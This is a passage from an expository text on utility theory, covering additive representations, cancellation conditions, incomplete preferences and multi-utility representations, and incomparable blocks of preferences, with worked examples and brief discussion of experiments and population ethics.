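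*Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* (Edelman, Gvozdeva and Slinko, 2011) gives an easy way to build such a ranking, adapted from Maclagan. In the museum example, we give a, b, c, d and e the values 7, 10, 20, 16 and 22 and rank the 32 selections by their totals, which are all different. The selection {a, b} totals 17 and {c} totals 20, with nothing in between. We then swap the two, so that the director prefers {a, b} to {c}, and do the same when d, e or both are added to both selections. The two selections in each pair are adjacent in the original ranking, so no other comparison changes. The new ranking is complete and transitive, and it satisfies preferential independence.

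Yet no values for the paintings produce it. The director now has the four strict preferences below, taken from Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg. The last five columns show +1 if a painting is in the preferred selection and −1 if it is in the other.

| Preferred | Other | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | {c} | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| {a, c} | {b, d} | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
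| {b, c} | {a, e} | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| {d, e} | {a, b, c} | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| **Sum** | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every painting appears as often in the preferred selections as in the others, so the two columns of selections have the same total value, whatever each painting is worth. But if values explained the director's preferences, the preferred selections would have to be worth more.

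Five is the smallest number of paintings for which this can happen. With five, there are always values that reverse none of the director's preferences, though they may turn some into ties. In this example, the values 2, 3, 5, 4 and 6 reverse none but turn several into ties, including all four in the table. With six paintings, as Edelman and colleagues note, such values may not exist.

### Scott's cancellation conditions

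Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also worked out what de Finetti's axioms lacked, and Dana Scott restated their answer in 1964 as a series of cancellation conditions. Take two lists of selections, A₁, …, Aₘ and B₁, …, Bₘ, such that every painting appears equally often in both lists. The condition says that if Aᵢ ≽ Bᵢ for every i from 1 to m − 1, then Bₘ ≽ Aₘ. One instance with m = 4 is:

if {a, b} ≽ {c}, {a, c} ≽ {b, d} and {b, c} ≽ {a, e}, then {a, b, c} ≽ {d, e}.

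The director violates this condition by strictly preferring {d, e} to {a, b, c}. Shorter lists would not have revealed the problem, because the conditions for m = 2 and m = 3 follow from de Finetti's axioms.

Any additive representation implies all the cancellation conditions, because the two lists have the same total value and so the A's can't be worth more in total. By Scott's theorem, the converse holds on a finite set, so complete and transitive preferences that satisfy every cancellation condition have an additive representation.

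*Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) sketches the proof, which treats the values of the paintings as unknowns. Each strict preference becomes an inequality, such as a + b − c > 0, and each indifference becomes an equation. There are finitely many selections, so the system is finite, and an additive representation is a solution to it.

A theorem that Motzkin published in 1951 shows that if such a system has no solution, we can multiply some of its inequalities and equations by whole numbers and add them so that all the unknowns cancel, leaving 0 > 0. If we write down each preference as many times as its multiplier, we get two lists in which every painting appears equally often, and these lists violate a cancellation condition. So if the preferences violate none of the conditions, the system has a solution. In the director's case every multiplier is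 1, and the row of zeros in the table is the contradiction 0 > 0.

The same argument works when attributes have more than two levels. We need one unknown for each level of each attribute, and the two lists must contain each level equally often. The bonus and leave example violates such a condition with m = 4.

For a finite set of options, we can determine whether an additive representation exists by solving a system of linear inequalities. Testing the cancellation conditions one by one is less practical, because checking them up to a fixed maximum length isn't always enough. For any chosen length, Gonzales constructs preferences that satisfy every condition up to that length but violate a longer one, even though two of the four attributes vary continuously.

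### How many attributes must be finely adjustable?

Many decisions combine attributes that we can adjust finely with others that we can't. In medicine, for example, money and length of life vary more or less continuously, but states of health often fall into a few categories. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* studies such cases with at least three attributes. It treats an attribute as solvable if, however we set the others, some amount of it makes the option exactly as good as any given alternative. Together with preferential independence and the Archimedean axiom, either of these is enough for an additive representation:

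- Two attributes are solvable, and the agent's trade-offs between them satisfy the Thomsen condition.
- Three attributes are solvable.

In the proof, we measure the solvable attributes first and then add the others one at a time. To value a move from poor health to good health, we look for the loss of money that exactly cancels it out. Preferential independence ensures that the value of this loss is the same whatever the person's other attributes are.

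One solvable attribute isn't enough. In Gonzales's counterexample, an option consists of an amount x (say, of money) and a level y, which is 0, 2, 4 or 6. The utility is x + y at the lower three levels. At the top level it is x + 6 + d²/2, where d is the distance from x to the nearest even number. These preferences satisfy preferential independence. They also satisfy the Thomsen condition, because the extra term d²/2 repeats every 2 units of money, which is also the spacing of the levels.

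Moving from level 0 to level 2 is worth the same as going from 0 to 2 units of money, and the same as going from 0.5 to 2.5 units. Moving from level 4 to level 6 is also worth the same as going from 0 to 2 units, but for an agent that starts with 0.5 units, the move is worth the same as going from 0.5 to 2.625. An additive representation would make all these gains equal, so 2.5 and 2.625 units would have the same value. They can't, because the agent always prefers more money.

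We also cannot drop the Thomsen condition when only two attributes are solvable. A finely adjustable commute can match any small change in bonus or leave, but a commute with only two possible lengths can change by only one amount. Preferential independence then restricts trade-offs of that size but leaves some freedom in smaller ones. Gonzales uses this freedom in *Additive Utility Without Solvability on All Components* to construct preferences that satisfy preferential independence but violate the Thomsen condition.

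An adjustable attribute with a short range may also fail to ensure that an additive representation exists. In another of Gonzales's examples, x and y can each be anything from 1 to 2, and z is either 1 or 2. The utility is ⅞(x + y) when z = 1 and [⅞(x + y)]² when z = 2. At each level of z, the agent ranks options by x + y, so an additive representation would have to be x + y plus a constant for each level, up to a change of scale.

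We can work out this constant from indifferences between the levels. An option with x + y = 2 at the upper level is as good as one with x + y = 3.5 at the lower level, which would make the upper level worth an extra 1.5. But x + y = 2.14 at the upper level is about as good as 4 at the lower level, which would make the upper level worth an extra 1.86. Preferential independence doesn't rule out this discrepancy, because equally good options at different levels never share a value of x or y. Gonzales therefore adds another axiom for such cases, requiring the scale to be the same at both levels.

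### Additive near every point but not overall

A set of options can be in one piece and still lack many combinations of attributes. Wakker (1993), in *Additive representations on rank-ordered sets II*, showed that one argument for an additive representation on such a set is invalid in general. The argument is to cover the set with small overlapping rectangles, find an additive representation on each, and rescale these one by one so that they agree where they overlap. Wakker found this argument in several earlier publications. *A Theory of Network Games Part 1* also uses it.

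In one of Wakker's examples, the options are the points (x, y) of a region shaped like a U, made from three overlapping rectangles:

- Left arm: x from 0 to 3 and y from −1 to 2.
- Base: x from 2 to 5 and y from −3 to 0.
- Right arm: x from 4 to 7 and y from −1 to 2.

The agent's utility is x + y, except in the part of the right arm where y is above 0. There it is x + 2y. Close enough to any option, these preferences have an additive representation. They even have one on the left arm and base together, and another on the base and right arm together.

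These preferences have no additive representation on the whole U. In the left arm, the agent is indifferent between (2, 1) and (3, 0), and between (2, 0) and (3, −1). So raising y from 0 to 1 is worth as much as raising it from −1 to 0, since each makes up for a drop in x from 3 to 2. In the right arm, the agent is indifferent between (5, 1) and (7, 0), so raising y from 0 to 1 makes up for a drop in x from 7 to 5. The agent is also indifferent between (6, 0) and (7, −1), and between (5, 0) and (6, −1), so raising y from −1 to 0 makes up for a drop from 7 to 6 or from 6 to 5. In this arm, then, raising y from 0 to 1 is worth twice as much as raising it from −1 to 0. An additive representation would have to use the same function of y in both arms, and no function can satisfy both requirements.

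Chateauneuf and Wakker (1993), in *From local to global additive representation*, give conditions under which the patching argument works. Suppose that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, that more of each attribute is always better, and that the set of options is open, meaning that it doesn't include its boundary. If the preferences have an additive representation near every option, they have one on the whole set as long as all of the following are connected:

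1. the set of options itself;
2. for each value of each attribute, the set of options with that value;
3. for each option, the set of options exactly as good as it.

The U is connected, but the options with y = 1 lie in two separate arms, so the arms can impose conflicting requirements on the function for y.

Another of Wakker's examples shows why sets of equally good options must be connected as well. The options are the points (x, y, z) in two boxes. In the first box, x runs from −18 to 0 while y and z run from −18 to 9. In the second, x runs from 0 to 18 while y and z run from −18 to 0. The agent scores each option by its total, x + y + z, except that in the first box any part of the total above 9 counts only half. Thus (−1, 8, 8) totals 15 but scores 12, and the agent is indifferent between it and (16, −2, −2), which also scores 12.

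Within each box, the total ranks options correctly, and preferential independence holds throughout. The boxes share enough attribute values that any additive representation would have to be the total, up to scale and a constant. But the total ranks (−1, 8, 8) above (16, −2, −2). The options with a score of 12 form two separate pieces, one in each box, and patching representations together doesn't ensure that both pieces get the same number.

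If every combination of attributes is an option and each attribute is connected, all three conditions hold. They also hold for rank-ordered sets, which contain only lists whose entries never increase, such as household incomes listed from richest to poorest. The theories of choice under risk that John Quiggin and David Schmeidler started require independence only within these sets.

Wakker showed that Debreu's result carries over to rank-ordered sets, except possibly at the best and worst options. Suppose each option is a pair of incomes (x, y), with 1 ≥ x ≥ y ≥ 0, and its utility is x·eʸ. Taking logarithms gives the additive representation ln x + y wherever x is above 0. The only other option is the worst one, (0, 0). The original function gives it a utility of 0, but the logarithm goes to minus infinity there. Every other additive representation is a rescaled version of this one, so none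 can give (0, 0) a finite value.

### How missing options affect uniqueness

When every combination of connected attributes is available, an additive representation is unique up to a common scale and a separate constant for each attribute. Gaps allow additive representations that differ in other ways. Suppose x and y each run from 0 to 1, z is 0, 4 or 9, and the agent ranks options by x + y + z. Changes in x and y can add at most 2, so they never make up for a change in z. Replacing 0, 4 and 9 with 0, 5 and 20 in the sum therefore leaves the ranking unchanged. The functions for x and y still have a common scale because the same values of x and y occur at every level of z.

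When two pieces of the set share no attribute values, each can have its own scale. Suppose attributes x and y are both between 0 and 1 in one piece, and both between 2 and 3 in another. The agent ranks options by x + y, so every option in the upper piece beats every option in the lower one. If we multiply the utilities in the upper piece by ten and leave the rest alone, its totals run from 40 to 60 instead of 4 to 6. The result is still an additive representation of the same preferences.

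In the original representation, raising x from 0 to 1 adds as much utility as raising it from 2 to 3, but in the new one it adds only a tenth as much. The agent's preferences therefore don't determine which gain is larger, although they still determine how gains compare within each piece. If the agent were indifferent between options in the two pieces over a range of utilities, those indifferences would fix the relative scale. Without them, two additive representations of the same preferences may agree on one piece and differ on the other. This is why, as Wakker points out, we can't always make two representations match by rescaling one of them when the region where they overlap is in separate pieces.

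## What represents preferences that are incomplete?

A single utility function can't represent incomplete preferences, but it can preserve some of the information in them. Aumann (1962) developed a counterpart to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory for agents with such preferences in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*.

Aumann thought all the axioms of expected utility were inaccurate as descriptions of real people, but he singled out completeness as "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", meaning that an agent could leave some options uncompared without making a mistake. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, point out that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves found it "very dubious" whether completeness was a suitable idealization.

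### A function that works in one direction

Suppose the collector from earlier can have the egg or the album, with or without an extra dollar. The collector prefers either object with the dollar to the same object without it, and has no other preferences. Here are two functions that respect these preferences:

| | Egg | Egg and $1 | Album | Album and $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **f** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
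| **g** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Aumann's functions give A a higher number than B if the agent strictly prefers A, and equal numbers if the agent is indifferent. But we can't recover the preferences from the numbers. The function f gives the egg 3 and the album 1, although the collector doesn't prefer the egg. Andrikopoulos (2020) explains in *Characterization of the existence of semicontinuous Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations* that if A has a higher number, we can conclude only that the agent doesn't strictly prefer B. The numbers are still useful for making decisions, because an agent that picks the option with the highest number never passes over one it strictly prefers.

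For lotteries over finitely many outcomes, the function can be an expected utility. Besides transitivity and Independence, Aumann assumed a weak form of continuity: if the agent strictly prefers a mixture of L and M to N whenever the mixture gives L some weight, then it doesn't strictly prefer N to M.

### Unanimity among several functions

Together, f and g represent the collector's preferences exactly. Both assign a higher number to the egg with a dollar than to the egg alone, and both do the same for the album. Whenever an egg is compared with an album, f and g rank them in opposite orders, and those are the pairs the collector doesn't rank.

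A set-of-utilities representation is a collection of functions such that A ≽ B exactly when every function assigns A at least as high a number as B. The agent is indifferent when every function assigns A and B equal numbers. It strictly prefers A when no function assigns A a lower number and at least one assigns it a higher number. If one function assigns A the higher number and another assigns B the higher number, the agent has a preference gap, meaning it neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them.

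Bosi and colleagues cite a result of Evren and Ok that every transitive preference has such a representation, provided that each option is weakly preferred to itself. For each option Z, we take the function that assigns 1 to the options weakly preferred to Z and 0 to the rest. If A ≽ B, then by transitivity A gets a 1 wherever B does. Conversely, if A gets a 1 wherever B does, then the function for Z = B assigns 1 to A, because it assigns 1 to B, and so A ≽ B.

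A set of utility functions can represent even the lexicographic order on the plane, which no single utility function represents. But the set must be uncountable. If we could list the functions, we could rescale each to lie between 0 and 1, multiply the nth by 1/2ⁿ and add them all up. The total would respect every strict preference and every indifference. Since the order is complete, the total would then be a single utility function for it, which is impossible.

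Functions that take only the values 0 and 1 add no information beyond the agent's comparisons. A representation is more informative if its functions must be expected utilities.

### The theorem for lotteries

Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved the main result in 2004. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, describes the version for a finite set of outcomes. There is a set U of utility functions on outcomes such that

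L ≽ M exactly when the expected utility of L is at least that of M for every u in U

if and only if the agent's preferences satisfy three axioms:

1. Every lottery is weakly preferred to itself, and preferences are transitive.
2. Independence holds.
3. For any lotteries K, L, M and N, the values of p from 0 to 1 at which pK + (1−p)L ≽ pM + (1−p)N form a closed set. In other words, if the weak preference holds for values of p that approach a limit, it also holds at the limit.

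Apart from the new form of continuity, these are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms without completeness.

The proof uses the change in probabilities from M to L, written L − M. By Independence, whether L ≽ M depends only on this change. Suppose L ≽ M, and L′ − M′ is the same change. If we mix each of L and M equally with M′, the agent still weakly prefers the mixture containing L. That mixture is the same lottery as an equal mixture of L′ and M, so Independence lets us remove M from both mixtures and conclude that L′ ≽ M′. A similar argument shows that only the direction of the change matters, not its size.

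We can collect all the directions that the agent weakly prefers. Independence and transitivity imply that the sum of any two directions in the collection is also in it, so the collection is a convex cone. Continuity implies that the cone is closed. By a standard theorem of geometry, a closed convex cone is the intersection of the half-spaces that contain it, where a half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. We can describe each half-space by assigning a number to each outcome. A change in probabilities is in the half-space if the sum of each outcome's change in probability times its number is at least zero. These numbers are a utility function, and the sum is the change in expected utility, so the half-space contains the changes that don't lower expected utility.

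Suppose a collector may end up with the egg, the album or nothing, and two functions, u and v, represent the collector's preferences. The function u assigns these outcomes 3, 1 and 0, while v assigns them 1, 3 and 0.

| Lottery | Expected u | Expected v |
|---|---|---|
| A: 50% egg, 50% album | 2 | 2 |
| B: 60% egg, 40% nothing | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| C: 80% egg, 20% nothing | 2.4 | 0.8 |

The collector strictly prefers A to B, although B offers a better chance of the egg. The collector neither prefers one of A and C to the other nor is indifferent between them, because C scores higher on u and A scores higher on v. This remains true if the chance of the egg in C is raised to 81%.

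Suppose a change adds *a* percentage points to the chance of the egg and *b* to the chance of the album. The collector weakly prefers the change when 3*a* + *b* ≥ 0 and *a* + 3*b* ≥ 0. On a graph of *a* and *b*, the changes that meet both conditions form a wedge. To give up one point of either object, the collector needs at least three points of the other. Going from B to A loses 10 points of egg and gains 50 of album, which is enough. Going from C to A gains the same 50 points of album but loses 30 of egg, so the gain is too small. If the wedge were as wide as a half-plane, a single function would describe it and the preferences would be complete.

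### How far the set is unique

Adding the function u + v to the set would not change the preferences it represents, because whenever u and v both rank one option at least as high as another, u + v does too. In general, two sets represent the same preferences exactly when we get the same closed cone of functions from each by adding constants, multiplying by positive numbers, adding functions together and taking limits.

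Each function therefore has its own zero and its own unit. We can double u and leave v unchanged, so the preferences don't determine how much u should count relative to v. Anyone who adds the two to get an overall utility for the collector has to choose the weights. The sum u + v gives the egg and the album 4 each, which would mean the collector is indifferent between them. The sum 2u + v gives them 7 and 5, which would mean the collector prefers the egg. Both sums are one-way functions of Aumann's kind, but neither represents the preferences.

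### When real-valued functions are not enough

McCarthy and colleagues study the same question for mixture spaces, which are sets whose members, like lotteries, can be mixed in any proportion. The answer depends on the dimension of the space, the number of independent directions in which its members can differ. The space of lotteries over n outcomes has dimension n − 1.

If a mixture space has finite or countably infinite dimension, Independence and a mild continuity condition guarantee that a set of real-valued functions that behave like expected utilities represents the preferences. The continuity condition is that if every mixture of L and M with some weight on L is strictly preferred to N, then M ≽ N. But on every mixture space of uncountable dimension, some preferences satisfy both conditions and have no such set. Leonetti finds the same division under a different continuity condition,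 for lotteries that each have finitely many possible outcomes. A set of utilities always exists if the set of all outcomes is countable, but may not exist if it is uncountable.

Stronger assumptions can restore the result. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's theorem covers some uncountable sets of outcomes, such as all amounts of money from $0 to $100, because it assumes a stronger form of continuity for them. McCarthy and colleagues instead add an axiom called countable domination. Roughly, it requires a countable list of comparisons such that the gain in any other comparison is at most a finite multiple of the gain in one on the list.

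If an agent puts safety lexicographically ahead of money, its preferences violate continuity, so a real-valued utility function can't represent them even when there are only three outcomes. We need a function that assigns each option a list of numbers, with the chance of survival first and money second, and we compare these lists in lexicographic order.

### The cost in continuity

In Debreu's theorem, continuity means that the options weakly better than any option x form a closed set, and so do those weakly worse. For complete preferences, this is equivalent to assuming that the options strictly better than x form an open set, and so do those strictly worse, because any option that isn't weakly better than x must be strictly worse. If preferences are incomplete, such an option may instead be incomparable to x, so the two assumptions are no longer equivalent.

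Schmeidler (1971), in *A Condition for the Completeness of Partial Preference Relations*, considered an agent whose set of options is connected, who weakly prefers each option to itself, whose preferences are transitive, and who strictly prefers at least one option to another. He showed that the agent's preferences are complete if, for every option, the sets of options weakly better and weakly worse than it are closed and the sets of options strictly better and strictly worse are open. An agent with gaps in its preferences that meets the other conditions therefore can't satisfy both the closedness and openness conditions.

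The proof uses the fact that in a connected set, only the whole set and the empty set are both open and closed. Suppose the agent strictly prefers a to b. The options that are strictly better than b or strictly worse than a form an open set. This set doesn't change if we replace "strictly" with "weakly", because an option that ties with b is strictly worse than a, and one that ties with a is strictly better than b. So the set is also closed. Since it contains a, it must contain every option.

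Suppose there is a gap between c and d. Then c is strictly better than b or strictly worse than a. We assume it is better than b, since the other case is a mirror image. By the first step, applied to c and b, d is strictly better than b or strictly worse than c. The gap rules out the second possibility, so c and d are both strictly better than b. The options strictly worse than both c and d form an open set. Replacing "strictly" with "weakly" again leaves the set unchanged, because an option that tied with c and was weakly worse than d would make d weakly preferred to c. The set is therefore also closed. But it contains b and not c, which is impossible if the set of all options is connected.

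*Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences* (2018) presents the theorem as a clear example of a technical requirement that leads to a substantive conclusion about behavior. Gorno and Rivello's *Connected Incomplete Preferences* (2020) describes a converse, due to Khan and Uyanık, which says that if the set of options is not connected, some incomplete preferences satisfy both kinds of continuity. For example, an agent might rank job offers with the same amount of leave by bonus, but never compare offers that include one week of leave with offers that include two.

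Lotteries over a finite set of outcomes do form a connected set, and for them Dubra (2011), in *Continuity and completeness under risk*, proved a similar result. Suppose preferences are transitive, satisfy Independence and include at least one strict preference, and each lottery is weakly preferred to itself. Then any two of the following conditions imply the third:

- Completeness.
- The Herstein–Milnor condition: for all lotteries L, M and N, the values of p at which pL + (1−p)M ≽ N form a closed set.
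- The Archimedean axiom for lotteries: if L is strictly preferred to M, then for every N there is some p strictly between 0 and 1 such that pL + (1−p)N is strictly preferred to M.

In a 2010 working paper, Dubra derives this from Schmeidler's theorem by showing that, given Independence, the Herstein–Milnor condition makes the weak sets closed and the Archimedean axiom makes the strict sets open.

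Preferences represented by a set of expected utilities satisfy the Herstein–Milnor condition, so if they have gaps, they must violate the Archimedean axiom. The collector's preferences are an example. A 50% chance of the egg has an expected u of 1.5 and an expected v of 0.5. A lottery with a 40% chance of the egg and a 30% chance of the album has the same expected u but an expected v of 1.3, so the collector strictly prefers it. But if we mix a small chance of getting nothing into the second lottery, no matter how small, its expected u falls below 1.5 and the strict preference becomes a gap.

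We could instead keep the strict sets open by saying that the collector strictly prefers one lottery to another only when both u and v are higher. This leaves a gap between the two lotteries above. If we mix the second with lottery A, the collector strictly prefers the mixture to the 50% chance of the egg, however little weight A gets. The weak preference disappears only when the weight reaches zero, so the weak sets are no longer closed. Schmeidler made this kind of choice in an earlier theory of markets (1969) that allowed consumers' preferences to be incomplete. *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (2021) explains that he assumed only open strict sets, and that assuming full continuity and transitivity would have brought completeness back unnoticed.

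Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık (2019), in *Completeness and transitivity of preferences on mixture sets*, note that no observation could in principle refute either continuity condition. Yet together the two conditions rule out unranked pairs of options, which we might hope to observe. Deriving completeness from two assumptions that look harmless therefore does not establish it.

Losing one form of continuity can also make an agent's best choices jump. *A Maximum Theorem for Incomplete Preferences* (Gorno and Rivello, 2020) gives the example of a consumer, Ann, who has one dollar to spend on two goods. Her preferences are represented by two functions, x + y and x + 2y, where x is the amount she buys of the first good and y the amount of the second. The first good costs a dollar and the second costs slightly more. If Ann spends everything on the first good, every other bundle she could afford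 has a lower value under the first function, so she strictly prefers none of them. This remains true as the second good's price falls toward a dollar. But when the price reaches a dollar, she strictly prefers to buy only the second good, which gives the same value under the first function and twice as much under the second.

### Unsettled beliefs and unsettled tastes

The collector can't rank the egg and the album even when there is no uncertainty. Other gaps exist only because the agent doesn't know how likely something is. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) sets out Truman Bewley's model of these gaps. The agent has one utility function and a set of probability distributions over the states of the world. It weakly prefers one option to another exactly when the first option's expected utility is at least as high as the second's under every distribution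 in the set.

Suppose an agent thinks the chance of rain is between 30% and 60%, and its utility equals its money. A bet that pays $10 if it rains is worth between $3 and $6, depending on which probability in that range we use. The agent prefers the bet to a certain $2 and prefers a certain $7 to the bet. There is a preferential gap between the bet and a certain $4, and the gap remains if we raise the $4 to $4.10.

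We can tell the two kinds of gap apart because Bewley's agent can rank any two certain outcomes. If the agent learned that the chance of rain was exactly 50%, the bet would be worth $5 and the gap would close. But facts about probabilities would not help the collector choose between a certain egg and a certain album. An agent can have both kinds of gap at once. *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences* (2019) uses a representation that requires agreement across every pairing of a probability distribution with a utility function.

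Nakamura and Yanagita also describe a model by Lehrer and Teper in which the agent weakly prefers one option to another if at least one distribution, rather than every distribution, supports it. These preferences are complete but not transitive. In the rain example, the agent is indifferent between the bet and $4, and between the bet and $4.10, but it strictly prefers $4.10 to $4. Reading the collector's gaps as indifference produces the same pattern.

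### When every function is a sum

Bewley's functions are expected utilities, so each is additive over states. Ann's two functions are each additive over goods. When every function in the set is additive, the agent's preferences still satisfy preferential independence and Scott's cancellation conditions, for the same reasons as when there is only one function.

The agent has no single rate for trading one attribute against another. Suppose two utility functions represent someone's preferences over job offers, one valuing a day of leave at $500 and the other at $1,000, and the person prefers an offer only when both functions rank it higher. They will give up $400 of bonus for an extra day but not $1,200. At $700 the functions disagree, so the person neither prefers one of the offers nor is indifferent between them.

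If there are finitely many options, we can use the same kind of linear inequalities as for complete preferences to check whether a set of sums exists, but we keep all the solutions instead of looking for one. The solutions represent the preferences if, for any two options the agent doesn't compare, some solutions give the first option a higher sum and others give the second a higher sum.

This gives a slightly stronger cancellation condition. Suppose Aᵢ ≽ Bᵢ for every i, and the A's together with k copies of y contain each attribute level as often as the B's together with k copies of x. Then the agent must weakly prefer x to y. With k = 1, this is Scott's condition. For complete preferences, larger values of k add nothing, because an agent that didn't weakly prefer x to y would strictly prefer y to x, which would already violate Scott's condition.

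*Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) describes this geometrically. The trades an agent favors form a cone, and the utility functions under which none of those trades lowers utility form another. If the agent weakly prefers one list of numbers to another exactly when the first is at least as high in every entry, the second cone consists of weighted sums of the entries with no negative weights.

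Attributes that vary continuously are harder to handle. Debreu's construction needs exact indifferences, but the person with two rates for leave is never indifferent between two different offers, because no two different offers have equal totals under both functions. We therefore can't construct even the first step of a standard sequence.

Lotteries offer another way to measure the functions. Nau's *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* starts from Anscombe and Aumann's axioms for options that give the agent a lottery in each state of the world. Without completeness, the axioms lead to a convex set of functions, each a sum over states. The utility function may differ from state to state, but at least one member of the set must combine a single utility function with a probability distribution. Nau needs a stronger axiom to ensure that every member has that form. The result is close to a version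 of Debreu's theorem for agents with incomplete preferences, but it relies on lotteries, which Debreu's theorem doesn't need.

### Do people have gaps?

The older evidence comes from people whose preferences seem to depend on how they are asked about them. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) reviews an experiment by Amos Tversky and colleagues in which some subjects chose directly between two options. Others filled in a missing figure to make the options equally good, and the researchers inferred from it which option they preferred. Of the 104 subjects who chose directly, 48% preferred one particular option, compared with only 12% of the 170 who did the matching task. The review takes such reversals as a sign that people have no clear preference between some options. People might instead have complete preferences that change with the question.

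Applying the small-improvement test to prices gives a sharper way to distinguish indifference from incomplete preferences. Gorno and Rivello imagine that Ann sometimes buys only the first good and sometimes only the second when they cost the same. If she is indifferent, she should always buy the first after the second becomes 50% more expensive. If she still sometimes buys the second, her preferences may be incomplete.

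Some recent experiments try to separate gaps from indifference. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), subjects can select several items from a menu. If the experimenters later draw that menu, a subject can take any item they selected for free but has to pay to switch to another. Someone who is indifferent between all the items has good reason to select them all. Someone with a gap might do the same to keep their options open, so telling the two apart depends on how selections change across menus.

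*Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) describes an experiment with 75 menus of lotteries in which subjects could answer "I'm not choosing now" for a fee. If the experimenters drew a menu the subject had deferred, the subject had to choose from it at the end. Someone who is indifferent between the lotteries has no reason to pay to defer. Paying is therefore better evidence of incomplete preferences than switching between options is, although a person might also pay because they expect to work out a definite preference by the end of the session.

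Most choice experiments don't let people abstain. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analyzed 154 subjects who repeatedly divided a budget among three assets at different prices. Only 20 (13%) made choices that fit some utility function perfectly, and none perfectly fit expected utility with equal probabilities for the three states. Most came fairly close. For at least two-thirds, shrinking the budgets by less than a tenth would remove all the conflicts with utility maximization. These conflicts could come from incomplete preferences, but also from intransitive preferences or mistakes. A perfect fit wouldn't prove that someone's preferences were complete, either, because a person with gaps in their preferences could resolve them by the same rule every time.

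## What if preferences split into blocks that are never compared with each other?

A large enough improvement to one option would close most of the gaps described so far. The collector, for example, might well prefer the egg to the album if the egg came with a million dollars. But some gaps never close. The agent that ranks job offers by bonus never compares an offer with one week of leave to an offer with two, however large a bonus we add to the one-week offer.

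We can find such divisions by drawing a graph. Each option is a dot, and a line joins two dots whenever the agent weakly prefers one of the options to the other. Two options belong to the same block if lines connect them, either directly or through other options. These blocks are called the connected components of the graph. The job offers form two blocks, one for each amount of leave.

Adding an option can merge blocks. If the only options are the egg and the album, each with or without a dollar, the collector's preferences form one block for the egg and one for the album. If we add the egg with a million dollars, and the collector prefers it to the other four options, all five form a single block. So if we only observe an agent choosing among a few similar options, its preferences may seem to split into separate blocks when they don't.

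### Local and global gaps

A gap between two options is local if a large enough improvement to one of them makes them comparable, and global if no improvement does. Gaps between blocks are always global. If an agent has no other gaps, then whenever it compares A with B and B with C, it also compares A with C. The collector's preferences lack this property, because the collector compares the egg with the egg plus a million dollars, and the egg plus a million dollars with the album, but doesn't compare the egg with the album.

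The distinction between local and global gaps comes from the philosopher Ralf Bader, whose view of population ethics includes global ones. Bader, in *Person-affecting utilitarianism*, defends same-number utilitarianism. On this view, one population is at least as good as another exactly when both have the same number of people and the first has at least as much total well-being:

D ≽ D′ exactly when |D| = |D′| and the sum of well-being in D is at least the sum in D′.

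Each population size is a block. A population of three people with well-being of 9, 4 and 3 is better than a population of three with 5 each, even if nobody belongs to both. But a population of four with 100 each is neither better nor worse than either of these, nor equally good.

Bader reaches this view by assuming that outcomes matter only because of how good they are for the people in them. To compare populations of different sizes, we would have to say that existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing. Bader argues that it can't, because such a comparison needs two lives and a person who never exists has none. A missing life also has no features that could make it better or worse than a real one. Bader thinks populations of the same size don't raise this problem because it makes no difference whose lives they are.

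*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) describes Bader as holding that two worlds that differ only in whether one person exists are incomparable, whatever that person's life is like. This view has a serious drawback, because it implies that adding someone who does nothing but suffer doesn't make a world worse. Other philosophers hold that only some lives are incomparable with non-existence, which avoids this result if lives of pure suffering are not among them.

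Global gaps also appear in an AI safety proposal for preventing agents from resisting shutdown. The proposal gives agents a separate block of preferences for each length of time they might run.

### Each block has its own scale

Suppose an agent's preferences are transitive and it compares every pair of options within each block. Then each block has its own utility function, as long as the block is finite or satisfies Debreu's order-density condition. In the job example, we can call the function u₁ for offers with one week of leave and u₂ for offers with two weeks.

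The two functions have no common scale. If we replace u₂ with 100·u₂ − 7 and leave u₁ alone, we still represent every preference the agent has, because each comparison involves only one of the functions. Even if we use the bonus in dollars as the utility in both blocks, none of the agent's preferences support the conclusion that an extra $1,000 is worth the same with one week of leave as with two.

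Lotteries within each block don't make utilities comparable across blocks. Even if the agent satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms within each block, u₁ and u₂ each have their own zero point and unit. Unlike the functions in an additive representation, they don't share a unit, so there is no exchange rate between the blocks.

### Two functions are enough for sure options

When each option's outcome is certain, two utility functions, f and g, can represent all the preferences, however many options each block contains. Suppose bonuses run from nothing to $10,000. We rescale the utilities in each block to between 0 and 1. We then define f so that every option in the two-week block gets a higher value than every option in the one-week block, and g so that the order of the blocks is reversed.

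| Offer | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| One week, no bonus | 0 | 2 |
| One week, $10,000 | 1 | 3 |
| Two weeks, no bonus | 2 | 0 |
| Two weeks, $10,000 | 3 | 1 |

Like the two functions for the collector's egg and album, f and g rank options in the same order within each block but in opposite orders between blocks. If bonuses had no upper limit, we could still fit the utilities into the range by replacing each utility t ≥ 0 with t/(1 + t).

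The same method works for any number of blocks that we can list as first, second, third and so on. If v(x) is the squeezed utility of an option x in block k, we can use

f(x) = 2k + v(x) and g(x) = −2k + v(x).

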